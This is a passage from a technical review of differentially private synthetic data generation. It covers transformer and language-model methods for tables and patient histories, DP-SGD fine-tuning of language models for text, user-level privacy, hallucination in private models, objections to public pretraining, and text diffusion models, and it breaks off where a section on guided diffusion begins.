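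Castellon and colleagues also explain why more data can't always rescue a method based on marginals. Suppose the method knows every marginal up to some size exactly. Like AIM, it then picks the distribution Q with the highest entropy H that agrees with them. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution P, a standard measure of mismatch, is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = H(Q) - H(P)$$

In the parity test with five features, the signs and the label have 32 equally likely combinations. Marginals that leave out a column are also consistent with all 64 possible combinations being equally likely, so the divergence is ln 64 − ln 32, or 0.69, at any epsilon. A transformer does not have this lower bound, but the theorem does not account for privacy noise, which usually matters more. On Adult, DP-TBART consistently beat AIM's detection score only at epsilons above 1,000.

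In *Privately generating tabular data using language models*, Sablayrolles, Wang and Karrer (2023) tested a similar four-layer transformer, SynLM, at epsilon 5. They measured the negative log-likelihood of real rows left out of training. Lower values are better, and a drop of 0.69 means the model gives a typical row twice the probability.

| Dataset | Columns | AIM | SynLM | SynLM without the trie |
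|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter | 6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Car | 7 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Adult | 15 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| Shopping | 18 | 28.0 | 22.9 | 34.4 |
| Marketing | 21 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 20.9 |
| Intrusion | 41 | 5.8 | 4.7 | – |
| Covertype | 55 | 36.2 | 28.5 | – |

On Shopping, a typical real row was about 160 times as likely under SynLM as under AIM, but AIM reproduced the marginals much more accurately. Both results are possible because a model can capture how values combine across many columns while getting each column's distribution slightly wrong. AIM is still the better choice for publishing counts and averages.

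Without the trie, SynLM did worse than AIM on all five datasets where the researchers tested this. A network the size of GPT-2, also trained from scratch, did worse than the small one. For both SynLM and AIM, the software read bins and category lists from the private data without accounting for the privacy loss, so the stated epsilon doesn't cover the whole procedure.

*PATE-TabTransGAN* (Youssef and Woźniak, 2026) uses an ordinary network to generate rows and a transformer to judge whether they look real. The transformer never sees the private rows. As in PATE-GAN, it learns from the noisy votes of many simple classifiers. At epsilon 3, the average AUC on Adult was 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for three private GANs whose figures came from an earlier paper. DP-FinDiff reached 0.77 on Adult at epsilon 1, though with different classifiers. In PATE-TabTransGAN's privacy accounting, lopsided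 votes add less to epsilon, so the reported value depends on the private votes and isn't a worst-case bound.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

Sablayrolles and colleagues suggested that a pretrained model might do better. Tran and Xiong tried this with Llama 2 7B in *Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis using Large Language Models* (2024). They found that plain DP-SGD fine-tuning often produced malformed rows, so their system, DP-LLMTGen, trains in two stages.

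1. The software invents random rows using the real column names, categories and numerical ranges, which it treats as public. The model learns the format from these rows by ordinary training, at no privacy cost.
2. The model trains on the private rows with DP-SGD.

The loss in the second stage is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{format}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{values}} + \beta\,L_{\text{numbers}}$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy on format tokens, such as "Age is", and on the values. A large α concentrates training on the values. The third term penalises numerical errors by their size, because cross-entropy treats 10.1 and 99.9 as equally wrong when the answer is 10.0. As written, this term compares the true number with the model's most likely tokens. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change those tokens, so the term provides almost no gradient unless the software approximates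 it.

On Adult at epsilon 1, classifiers trained on DP-LLMTGen's rows had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for RAP, a marginal-based method. But the comparison didn't include AIM. Tran and Xiong also worked on the later Tab-PE paper, where they and their colleagues write that transformers and language models have narrowed the gap to marginal methods but still lag behind them.

*DP-2Stage* (2024) took a similar approach at about the same time, using the much smaller GPT-2. Nnona (2026) reports in *CoRTeC* that DP-2Stage's first stage uses either a public table or artificial rows drawn uniformly from the private table's ranges. The artificial rows can leak an outlier before DP-SGD starts, as Ganev and colleagues showed for other generators. A public table avoids that leak, but its columns and values may differ from the private table's.

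### Why long histories defeat marginal methods

So far, each person has contributed one row. A hospital patient may have dozens of rows, and a privacy guarantee for single rows protects that patient only weakly.

Rosenblatt, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data*, instead treat each person's whole table as the privacy unit. To use AIM with that unit, they had to flatten each table into one row. Ten readings of nine vital signs become 90 columns, with a separate column for heart rate at each reading.

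Those 90 columns form 4,005 pairs. If a method measured every pair at epsilon 2 and a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, each count would get noise with a standard deviation of about 220. Measuring only the 90 single columns and the 81 pairs of consecutive readings of the same vital sign would cut the standard deviation to about 45, but the method would then miss any pattern that skips a reading.

Suppose half the patients have a heart rate that goes high, normal, high, and the other half have one that goes low, normal, low. Among neighbouring pairs, high and low readings are equally common before a normal reading and equally common after it. A maximum-entropy model fitted to these pair frequencies therefore gives a quarter of its patients the sequence high, normal, low and another quarter the sequence low, normal, high. Half of its patients have a sequence that no real patient has, although every neighbouring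 pair has the right frequency.

Flattening also wastes data. The change from the first reading to the second often follows the same rule as the change from the second to the third, but flattening treats the two changes as unrelated. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it can learn the rule from every change.

### How PATH trains on whole histories

PATH, a system by Rosenblatt and colleagues, writes a patient's table as text, beginning with the column names and numbering the rows. In each pass over the data, it splits each patient's history at a random point and trains the model to predict the later rows from the earlier ones. Each patient therefore provides one example per pass, and DP-SGD clips the gradient of that example, so the privacy guarantee covers the patient's whole history.

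PATH fine-tunes Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. It keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. In the 4B model, the adapters still have about 210 million trainable parameters. At a noise multiplier of 0.4, the noise vector is about 5,800 times as long as the clipping limit, while the sum of 256 clipped gradients in a batch is at most 256 times the limit. The model can still learn because the gradients are concentrated in relatively few directions and the noise is spread over all of them. At a multiplier of 10, the model failed to learn effectively.

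PATH has no separate stage for learning the format. It generates one row at a time, repairs small errors and stops a table early if a row is invalid. It generates more tables than it needs, then finds the ten synthetic tables nearest to each private table and gives each of them a vote. It adds noise to the vote totals and keeps the tables with the highest noisy totals. This selection uses 0.5 of the budget when the total epsilon is 2.

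### How much better was PATH?

The main test used vital signs from 102,864 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, with 4 to 50 readings per patient. In the table, "Direct" is the marginal method that measures only the 171 marginals described above.

The trajectory distance is based on how far each synthetic table is from its nearest real training table, using an alignment that can stretch one series to fit another. It compares the spread of these distances with the spread for real patients outside the training set. The transition error measures how poorly the synthetic data reproduces the probability of moving from one range of values to another between readings. Lower values are better in every column.

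| Method | Epsilon | Trajectory distance | Error in single columns | Transition error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 2 | 0.74 | 9.7 | 0.74 |
| Direct | 2 | 0.80 | 8.6 | 0.56 |
| PATH, 1B | 2 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 0.36 |
| PATH, 4B | 2 | 0.29 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| AIM | 10 | 0.73 | 5.7 | 0.62 |
| PATH, 4B | 0.5 | 0.34 | 3.0 | 0.38 |
| Sample of 10,000 real patients | – | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

At epsilon 2, PATH's 4B model had a 61% lower trajectory distance and a 48% lower transition error than AIM. Direct had a lower transition error than AIM, and the 4B model's was 31% lower than Direct's. It was still more than 20 times that of a real sample.

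Some of PATH's lead probably comes from weak baselines. Direct's error in the temperature column averaged 25 degrees at epsilon 2 and 21 at epsilon 10. A fivefold increase in epsilon helped so little that privacy noise can't be the main cause. Binning is the likelier cause, because a single absurd temperature can stretch a bin over a huge range. The marginal methods also learned only from patients with at least ten readings, cut to ten, although the median patient had seven. Their synthetic patients would therefore have differed from typical ones even without privacy noise.

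A test on simulated data avoids the problem of extreme values. Rosenblatt and colleagues generated sequences from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and determines the readings. At epsilon 2, AIM was more accurate on single columns (an error of 0.43 against 0.95 for the 4B model), and PATH's transition error was only 16% lower than AIM's. But PATH did far better on whole sequences. Its sequences were 58 units from the real ones when scored by their probability under the true model, compared with 374 for AIM. This is better evidence that transformers capture long histories than the MIMIC-IV result is.

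The third dataset consisted of requests to New York City's 311 line for non-emergency services, grouped by property. The marginal methods couldn't handle its many categories and coordinates, so they provide no baseline here. At epsilon 10, the 4B model scored 0.63 on a measure of overlap with real data, compared with 0.88 for a real sample. A classifier could tell the model's tables from real ones with an AUC of 0.95. The privacy guarantee covers one property's requests, so it is weaker for someone who makes requests about several properties.

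PATH's stated epsilons may be too low. The software shuffles the patients, and the paper reports a noise multiplier of 0.4 for an epsilon of about 10. The exact Gaussian formula gives an epsilon of about 18.5, at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, for one pass in a fixed order at that multiplier. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues found that shuffling barely reduces the worst-case privacy loss when the noise is this low. PATH also treats the distribution of history lengths as public. Still, the 4B model at a stated epsilon of 0.5 beat AIM at epsilon 10 on every measure in the table, so it would still lead on MIMIC-IV after a large correction.

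The exact percentages are less reliable. A higher epsilon means less noise, which should improve the results, but on MIMIC-IV the 4B model's trajectory distance was 0.34 at epsilon 0.5, 0.29 at 2, 0.41 at 4 and 0.38 at 10. Rosenblatt and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the simulated data and suspect that the model overfits to outliers when there is less noise. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it.

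### Do language models need to see the private rows?

Swanberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting a language model through an interface could help, without any private training. They adapted Private Evolution so that a language model wrote the candidate rows, but Nnona reports that it did no better than simple baselines on New York taxi data. They also had a model write rows from the column names alone, then used these as public data for a marginal method or reweighted them to match noisy counts. On Adult, this didn't improve on MST, a marginal method that came before AIM. Tab-PE later made Private Evolution's voting process work by replacing the language model with simple random changes.

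CoRTeC, Nnona's own system, gives a language model much more information. It uses the whole privacy budget on a file of noisy counts, including a histogram of every column for each outcome within groups of similar people. A language model then writes rows to match the counts, and a selection step keeps those that fit best. A maximum-entropy model can write the rows instead. With that model and no language model, classifiers trained on synthetic Adult rows at epsilon 2 came within 0.02 AUC of classifiers trained on a real sample of the same size. The method was less accurate on pairs of columns because it chooses its measurements in advance.

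Nnona also ran the language models with neutral column names, and with the original names but no counts. Most of the usefulness came from the counts and the selection step, and the language model added what it could infer from the column names. This weakens the case for fine-tuning a language model on private rows when the table has one row per person. Fine-tuning might still help with long histories, which CoRTeC's counts don't describe.

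### Could the models have seen the test data before?

DP-TBART and SynLM started from random weights, so pretraining did not contribute to their results. It may have helped the fine-tuned language models. Adult and Bank are old public datasets, and a model that had memorised their rows would need to learn less from the private gradients. This advantage would disappear on a hospital's unpublished table, although general knowledge, such as the fact that graduates tend to earn more, would still help.

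Tran and Xiong concluded that contamination was not a significant problem for DP-LLMTGen. Three of their five datasets appeared after Llama 2's training data ended. On one of these, Food, DP-LLMTGen's error in three-column marginals at epsilon 1 was 0.33, only slightly better than RAP's 0.35. On Adult, it was 0.10 against 0.32. This difference gives some reason for caution, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 had memorised Adult. Even the real training rows for Food had an error of 0.22 against the test rows, which suggests a small dataset where no method could do very well.

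New York's 311 requests in PATH's test also date from after Gemma 3's August 2024 cutoff, so the model can't have memorised them. But its training data may have included the same streets and complaint types, because the city has published similar requests since 2010. The simulated data is a stricter test because its columns have invented names such as "Glomozole". On that data, the 1B model's transition error at epsilon 2 was 1.03, about twice AIM's, although it had matched the 4B model on MIMIC-IV. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that the 1B model's pretraining data included data similar to the hospital readings. That is a weaker explanation for the 4B model's results, which were good on both datasets.

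Other tests could separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned from the private data. Researchers could fine-tune the same model with neutral column names, as Nnona did with models that were only prompted, or train the same network from random weights. They could also reverse a familiar relationship in the private table, for example by swapping the income labels so that graduates appear to earn less. If the synthetic rows still showed graduates earning more, the model would be relying on pretraining instead of the private data.

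## How well does private fine-tuning of language models work for text?

Private fine-tuning works well when the private text calls for skills that a pretrained model already has, such as writing a review or a chat reply. In the early studies, most scores at epsilons of 3 to 7 were 3% to 12% below those of ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning works much less well for teaching a model new facts, and its success depends on public text that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

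### The standard recipe

1. The developer takes a language model that someone has already pretrained on public text, mostly from the web.
2. The software puts a short prefix before each private text to describe it. For Yelp reviews, Yue and colleagues used the product type and the review score in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2023).
3. DP-SGD fine-tunes the model on these examples.
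4. The developer gives the finished model a prefix, such as "restaurant" with a score of 2, and the model writes a review to match. Repeating this produces a synthetic dataset with labels.

The last step is post-processing, so the developer can generate any number of texts. But if the prefixes follow the exact label frequencies of the private data, those frequencies need their own share of the privacy budget.

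Small changes to training and sampling affect the quality of the synthetic text. In *Harnessing Large-Language Models to Generate Private Synthetic Text* (2023), Kurakin and colleagues calculated the loss only on the private text and left out the prefix, because the developer always supplies it. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this improved the synthetic data. Kurakin and colleagues also recommended sampling directly from the model's probabilities, while other researchers prefer to exclude the least likely tokens, which gives more polished text.

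### Why large batches help

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that earlier attempts had failed partly because they copied the small batches and low learning rates of ordinary fine-tuning. Private training did best with large batches, high learning rates and a clipping limit so low that it shortened nearly every gradient, since a higher limit adds more noise than necessary.

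Increasing the batch size helps only up to a point. Suppose training takes 400 steps on 42,000 texts at epsilon 3. A batch of 500 needs a noise multiplier of roughly 0.75, and a batch of 4,000 needs roughly 2.8, so the ratio of noise multiplier to batch size falls from about 0.0015 to 0.0007. Using all 42,000 texts at every step requires a multiplier of about 28, which leaves the ratio at about 0.0007 but takes ten times the computation.

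### What per-example gradients cost in memory

DP-SGD must compute the length of each example's gradient before clipping it. The most straightforward way is to store every example's gradient, which takes a lot of memory. In GPT-2, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors has about 38.6 million entries, so the gradients for that matrix alone take up about 1.5 gigabytes for ten examples.

Li and colleagues avoid this with "ghost clipping", which calculates a gradient's length without building the gradient. At each position t in a text, a layer receives an input vector a, and ordinary training already computes a vector g that describes how the loss depends on the layer's output. The squared length of the layer's gradient is

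$$\|\nabla_W L\|^2 = \sum_{s,t} (a_s \cdot a_t)(g_s \cdot g_t)$$

which needs only dot products between positions. For a text of 512 tokens, these fill two tables with about half a million numbers in total, instead of 38.6 million. The software then multiplies each example's loss by its clipping factor and runs a second backward pass, which yields the sum of the clipped gradients directly. In tests, this used about a third as much memory as the Opacus library and almost as little as ordinary training. If a batch is still too large, the software can process it in portions and add the noise once at the end.

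Low-rank adapters, the pairs of thin matrices that PATH trained on hospital records, also save memory because the pretrained weights stay frozen. Rank-16 adapters for a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix have 32,768 trainable numbers instead of about a million. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021), adapters reduced the memory needed to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model, from 27.9 gigabytes to 6.1, and the time for each pass over the data from 715 seconds to 271.

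Adapters also shorten the noise vector by reducing the number of trained parameters. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rank-8 adapters cut that number about a hundredfold, which makes the noise about a tenth as long. Yu and colleagues argued that adapters protect what the model learned in pretraining, because noise can't disturb the frozen weights. Their results seemed at first to confirm this. Across four sentence-classification tasks, the smaller RoBERTa-Base averaged 87.2% accuracy with adapters and only 68.5% when DP-SGD updated every weight.

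But Li and colleagues got good results from updating every weight. Yu and colleagues then attributed their own poor result to unsuitable settings and low numerical precision. In Li and colleagues' main text-generation test at epsilon 8, updating every weight and using adapters scored almost the same. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, although their noise vectors are longer, so the length of the noise vector is a poor guide to quality here. The dependable reason to use adapters is that they save memory and time.

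### The founding results

The next table compares private fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written references, on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Task | Model | Source | Epsilon | Private | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences (accuracy) | RoBERTa-Large | Yu and colleagues | 6.7 | 90.3% | 93.4% |
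| Describing restaurants (BLEU) | GPT-2 Large | Yu and colleagues | 6.0 | 66.7 | 70.4 |
| Describing restaurants (BLEU) | GPT-2 | Li and colleagues | 3 | 61.5 | 69.5 |
| Describing Wikipedia facts (BLEU) | GPT-2 XL | Yu and colleagues | 6.8 | 43.8 | 48.1 |
| Chat replies (perplexity) | DialoGPT-medium | Li and colleagues | 8 | 16.8 | 14.3 |

In the last test, human raters scored the private model's replies 3.09 on average, compared with 3.26 for the non-private model's replies and 3.74 for replies written by people. The difference between the two models' scores was within the margin of error.

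These models had to turn a given table of facts into a sentence or continue a given conversation. Generating a dataset from a two-word prefix, which they didn't have to do, is harder because the model must also supply the content.

Pretraining accounts for much of the success. When Li and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 network from random weights at epsilon 8, it scored 24 on the restaurant task, while the pretrained version scored 63. Training from random weights does far better without privacy, so DP-SGD makes a model much more dependent on pretraining. It also helps to make the task resemble pretraining. For classification, Li and colleagues had the model fill in the missing word in "It is ___" with "awesome" or "terrible". On film reviews, this was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than attaching a new, untrained classifier.

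### Recent results

Private fine-tuning still gives the best synthetic text when there is plenty of data, according to a guide by Ponomareva and colleagues. They recommend it for collections of more than about 10,000 texts at epsilons of around 10, and advise against it for fewer than 5,000 texts or epsilons below 1. Recent projects have used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the guide describes work by Tan and colleagues (2025) in which a model of 140 million parameters matched or slightly beat one of 1.5 billion. The smaller model received the topic of each text as a prefix, so it had less to learn from the noisy gradients.

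Developers can also use a small part of the privacy budget to correct the output. For a total epsilon of 10, the guide suggests using 9 for fine-tuning and 1 for a noisy vote. The vote is like PATH's, except that the private texts vote for groups of similar synthetic texts instead of single ones.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report newer figures in *DP-RFT*, which mainly presents a method that avoids DP-SGD. As a baseline, they trained two small models directly on private text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly. These scores measure the private models themselves, not the synthetic text they might write. Each dataset provided 2,000 texts, except the meeting transcripts, which provided only 700.

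| Dataset | GPT-2, non-private | GPT-2, epsilon 4 | GPT-2, epsilon 1 | BERT-small, non-private | BERT-small, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.6% | 20.8% | 6% |
| BBC news | 39.1% | 40.1% | 39.3% | 18.0% | 6.9% |
| Chatbot conversations | 51.0% | 48.0% | 47.1% | 19.6% | 5.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | 47.0% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 32.8% | 8.0% |

GPT-2's excellent scores are probably weak evidence of how well private learning works. On two datasets the private model beat the non-private one, which suggests that non-private training overfitted the 2,000 texts or used poor settings. The scores also hardly change between epsilon 4 and epsilon 1, as one would expect if the model had learned little from the private text and relied mostly on its pretraining. A score for GPT-2 before any fine-tuning would show whether it did, but the comparison doesn't include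 one.

BERT-small is a better test of how much a model can learn under DP-SGD. It was pretrained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and the researchers changed it to predict each token from only the earlier ones. It therefore had to learn a new task from the private data, and at epsilon 1 it lost at least 60% of its non-private accuracy on every dataset. Xu and colleagues explain this loss the same way.

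### Protecting a text or protecting a user

Most papers on private text use a single example as the privacy unit, and many never discuss the choice. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that comparing results across different privacy units is largely meaningless. If a developer splits each article into paragraphs and treats every paragraph as a record, the dataset appears larger and the results improve, but each article gets a weaker guarantee. Software that packs several short texts into one training sequence can change the privacy unit without the developer noticing.

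A developer can protect all of a user's texts by training on only one text per user, but this wastes data. The alternatives are to clip the gradient from each text and add enough noise to cover all of a user's texts, or to clip each user's combined gradient.

Suppose 5,000 customers have each written 10 messages, and every training step uses all of them. If DP-SGD clips each message's gradient to a length of 1, one customer can move the sum by 10, so the noise must be ten times as large as it would be to protect a single message. That noise is then divided by 50,000 messages. If the software instead averages each customer's 10 gradients and clips the result to 1, one customer can move the sum by only 1. The noise is then a tenth as large, but it is divided by only 5,000 customers, so the noise in the average is the same with both methods.

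The two methods differ in how much signal remains after clipping. Clipping by user averages the gradients from a user's texts first, so the differences between them cancel before clipping, just as they do when a diffusion model's gradients are averaged over several noise levels. Clipping by user should therefore work better when each user's texts are varied.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles and colleagues, 2024) derives a tight user-level guarantee for sampling and clipping single examples, then compares that method with sampling and clipping whole users, using equal compute. Clipping by user generally did better when users had diverse texts, especially when the privacy requirement was strict or a lot of compute was available. Clipping by example still did better in some settings. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua and colleagues, 2024) also compares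 user-level DP-SGD with extending an example-level guarantee to groups of texts, and studies how to choose which texts to keep from each user.

User-level protection is already used commercially for small models. Ponomareva and colleagues describe phone-keyboard language models trained on data spread across users' devices, with each device counted as one user. Documents with several authors are still hard to handle because the developer has to decide whose limit they count towards.

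### Private models learn few new facts

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training makes a model more likely to write fluent but false text. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. They chose this older model because its pretraining data is public and ends in 2020, so they could include 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that it had never seen.

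The model then wrote an article for each of these titles. A second language model split the articles into individual claims and checked each one against the real Wikipedia page. The next table gives the average percentage of supported claims.

| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on other Wikipedia articles only | 30.3% | 52.6% |
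| Private fine-tuning, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private fine-tuning, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all the articles | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private training increases hallucination, which is true relative to ordinary training on the same articles. The second row suggests that the private model mostly failed to learn the new facts but still wrote confident articles. The model in that row had learned Wikipedia's style without seeing the test articles, and it was slightly less accurate than the private models. Ordinary training on the test articles added 7.4 points on AI topics and 3.5 on science topics, while private training at epsilon 8 added only 1.3 and 0.9. Differential privacy is partly meant to keep a model from learning facts that appear in only one record.

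The gap between the private and non-private models was larger in human checks than in automatic scores. Five computer science students checked claims from 30 AI articles by the non-private model and the one with epsilon 16. Among the articles that had scored well automatically, they found support in the source for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Yet the private models often had lower perplexity on the science articles, which means they predicted the real text better while stating fewer correct facts. Perplexity alone is therefore a poor test of whether synthetic text is accurate.

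One likely cause is that private training flattens the model's predictions. Suppose a model gives the right year a probability of 97% and three wrong years 1% each. If noise changes these to 70% and 10%, the model still ranks the right year first but writes a wrong one 30% of the time. GPT-J's predictions kept their ranking on facts from its pretraining, and its accuracy on them hardly changed, but the ranking shifted on the new articles.

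Repetition should help a model learn a fact under differential privacy, because a fact that appears in many records isn't specific to any one of them. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At epsilon 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at epsilon 13 or below the model learned none, even at 60 repetitions. The experiment had only 30 invented facts, so these thresholds may not apply to a large company's data, where the same epsilon can require much less noise relative to the batch. But they suggest that a privately fine-tuned model is unlikely to learn the details of a treatment from a few dozen hospital notes.

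The study also tested VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start. About 43.2% of its claims on AI topics and 39.5% on science topics were supported, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy.

### Shorter and less varied text

Yue and colleagues found that synthetic texts from privately trained models tend to be shorter than the real ones. According to Ramesh and colleagues, two 2025 studies, by Ngong and colleagues and by Çano and Habernal, also found shorter outputs, and the Ngong study found harm to grammar, fluency and coherence.

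Ponomareva and colleagues suspect that the generated texts are shorter because differential privacy generally tends to do the most harm to unusual examples, such as very long texts. Flatter predictions could also contribute. If noise adds 0.5% to the probability of the end-of-text marker at every position, only about 13% of texts that should run to 400 tokens will reach that length.

Most research on private synthetic text has used texts of at most a few hundred tokens. That is long enough for reviews and short emails, but not for many medical records or legal documents. A developer who needs longer texts could split them into overlapping pieces, though this weakens the privacy guarantee for each whole document.

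### The objection to public pretraining

In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2024), Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini argue that calling a model "privacy-preserving" is misleading when its epsilon covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr also co-wrote the study by Li and colleagues that helped establish the method.

Their main concern is that text on the public web can still be sensitive. GPT-2 memorised the phone number of a man they call Peter W., who had posted it years earlier with some technical documents. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at epsilon 0.1 and the model then outputs his number, the privacy guarantee has technically held because it covers only the customers' messages, but Peter is unlikely to be satisfied with that. Other people never chose to publish their data. GPT-2's training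 text included a log of a private online chat about politics, and its participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it.

Yu and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the pretrained models were already public, so any harm to the people in the pretraining data had already occurred. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini disagree, because putting a model into new products spreads the information further. They compare this to doxing, which harms people even when it only collects details that were already public but hard to find. I think fine-tuning an existing model doesn't create the leak, but a company that advertises the result as private is promising privacy to the people in the pretraining data, whom its epsilon doesn't protect.

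The second objection is that the usual tests are too easy. Researchers typically pretrain on web text and then treat other web text as private, so the model may need to learn very little from the private text. A high score on such a test reflects pretraining more than private learning. In images, for example, OpenAI's CLIP model classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly without training on any of them, which counts as perfect privacy (epsilon zero).

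The newer experiments on text give this objection some support. GPT-2's scores were nearly constant in Xu and colleagues' tests, as one would expect if most of its performance came from pretraining, and GPT-J learned little from private articles whose content was new to it. But Ponomareva and colleagues rate private fine-tuning as better than the alternatives at handling data that differs from the pretraining text. These findings are compatible, because a model could learn a company's vocabulary and format from thousands of examples while missing facts that appear in only a few. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also acknowledge later work that got good results on medical scans after public pretraining, but they note that it didn't include a model trained privately from scratch, so it can't show how much the pretraining helped. Better evidence for text would come from fine-tuning a model on confidential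 documents unlike anything on the web and comparing its scores before and after.

Their third objection is that people who use the finished model may have to send their private messages to a company's server, because the best results come from large models that don't fit on a phone. A smaller model could run on the phone, but might need weaker privacy for its training data to be equally accurate. They acknowledge that this trade-off has become less severe as small models have improved. It also matters less when the goal is synthetic data, because a company can fine-tune a large model privately, use it to write a synthetic dataset, and train a small model for phones on that dataset without further privacy loss. The people whose texts train the large model would still have to trust the company with those texts.

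Pretraining only on carefully chosen text, or text whose authors have agreed to its use, would answer the first objection without giving up fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also recommended curating public data more carefully for real applications. The other option is to apply differential privacy to the pretraining itself. This takes far more computation, and VaultGemma's factual errors suggest that it also loses some of the knowledge that makes pretrained models useful.

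## What alternatives are there to private fine-tuning for text?

Developers can generate private synthetic text without fine-tuning an autoregressive model with DP-SGD. One alternative applies DP-SGD to a text diffusion model, but this did badly in the first tests. Most other methods don't compute gradients on private text. They add noise to something simpler, such as average embeddings, votes or the choice of each token, and generate the text with a model trained on public text. These methods are most useful when the private dataset is small or epsilon is low, but the large advantages reported in some recent papers are partly due to weak baselines.

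### How text diffusion works

A text diffusion model works on a whole passage at once. Older models turn each token into a vector and add Gaussian noise to it, as TabDDPM does to numerical columns. Masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, instead replace a random share of the tokens with a mask marker during training, and a transformer learns to predict the hidden tokens from those that remain. Generating a text takes many steps.

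1. The software starts with a passage made only of mask markers.
2. The network gives a probability for every possible token at every masked position, and the software samples one token for each.
3. The software keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities and masks the others again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, masking fewer tokens each time, until the text is complete.

The software has to mask some tokens again because it samples each position independently. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, a draft may contain "New Angeles". Masking "Angeles" again lets the network predict a word that fits "New".

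### Text diffusion under DP-SGD

Ochs and Habernal (2024), in *Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models*, were the first to train text diffusion models with DP-SGD. They hoped that models built to remove noise would cope well with privacy noise, as image models seemed to. They compared three diffusion models of the older kind with three autoregressive ones. For each model, they trained a classifier on 1,000 generated texts, either to separate spam from ordinary emails or to identify which of five mental-health forums a post came from. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on real texts.

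| Model | Type | Emails, epsilon 3 | Emails, epsilon 8 | Emails, non-private | Posts, epsilon 3 | Posts, epsilon 8 | Posts, non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Autoregressive | 77% | 82% | 81% | 29% | 32% | 23% |
| BLOOM | Autoregressive | 55% | 49% | 94% | 34% | 49% | 58% |
| Phi-1.5 | Autoregressive | 78% | 85% | 80% | 26% | 46% | 43% |
| GENIE | Diffusion | 63% | 53% | 83% | 40% | 43% | 39% |
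| SeqDiffuSeq | Diffusion | 58% | 57% | 57% | 21% | 34% | 31% |
| DiffuSeq | Diffusion | 45% | 55% | 94% | no text | no text | 50% |

GENIE and BART make the fairest comparison because they had the same pretraining data. BART scored far higher on emails, but GENIE scored 11 points higher on forum posts. GENIE's posts were mostly incoherent, so they probably helped the classifier through single words typical of a forum. On two further datasets, app reviews and drug reviews, every private model scored close to chance. The scores are also erratic. Phi-1.5 did better on emails at epsilon 8 than without privacy, so small differences in the table mean little.

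DiffuSeq shows how much diffusion models depend on pretraining. When Ochs and Habernal trained it privately from random weights, it produced no text. They then started from a version pretrained on pairs of questions from Quora, but under DP-SGD it often repeated a single word. The diffusion models were also slower than the autoregressive models, which generated 1,000 texts 36 times as fast as GENIE and 250 times as fast as DiffuSeq.

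Ochs and Habernal acknowledge that their settings may not have been the best for diffusion. Earlier successes with diffusion models also involved much shorter texts, averaging about 20 words in one summarisation dataset, compared with 264 for the emails.

Larger models have since narrowed the gap. Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, used DP-SGD to fine-tune low-rank adapters for LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). At epsilon 1, each model generated 2,000 synthetic medical abstracts based on the PubMed collection. BERT-small, trained on LLaDA's abstracts, correctly predicted the next token of real abstracts 25.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 25.2% when trained on Dream's abstracts and 24.9% when trained on those from the autoregressive Llama 3 8B, which was also fine-tuned with DP-SGD and adapters. The earlier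 failures therefore seem more likely to be due to weak pretraining than to diffusion itself.

### Guided diffusion

For Pang and colleagues, those fine-tuned models were only baselines. Their own method leaves the diffusion model unchanged and has three stages.

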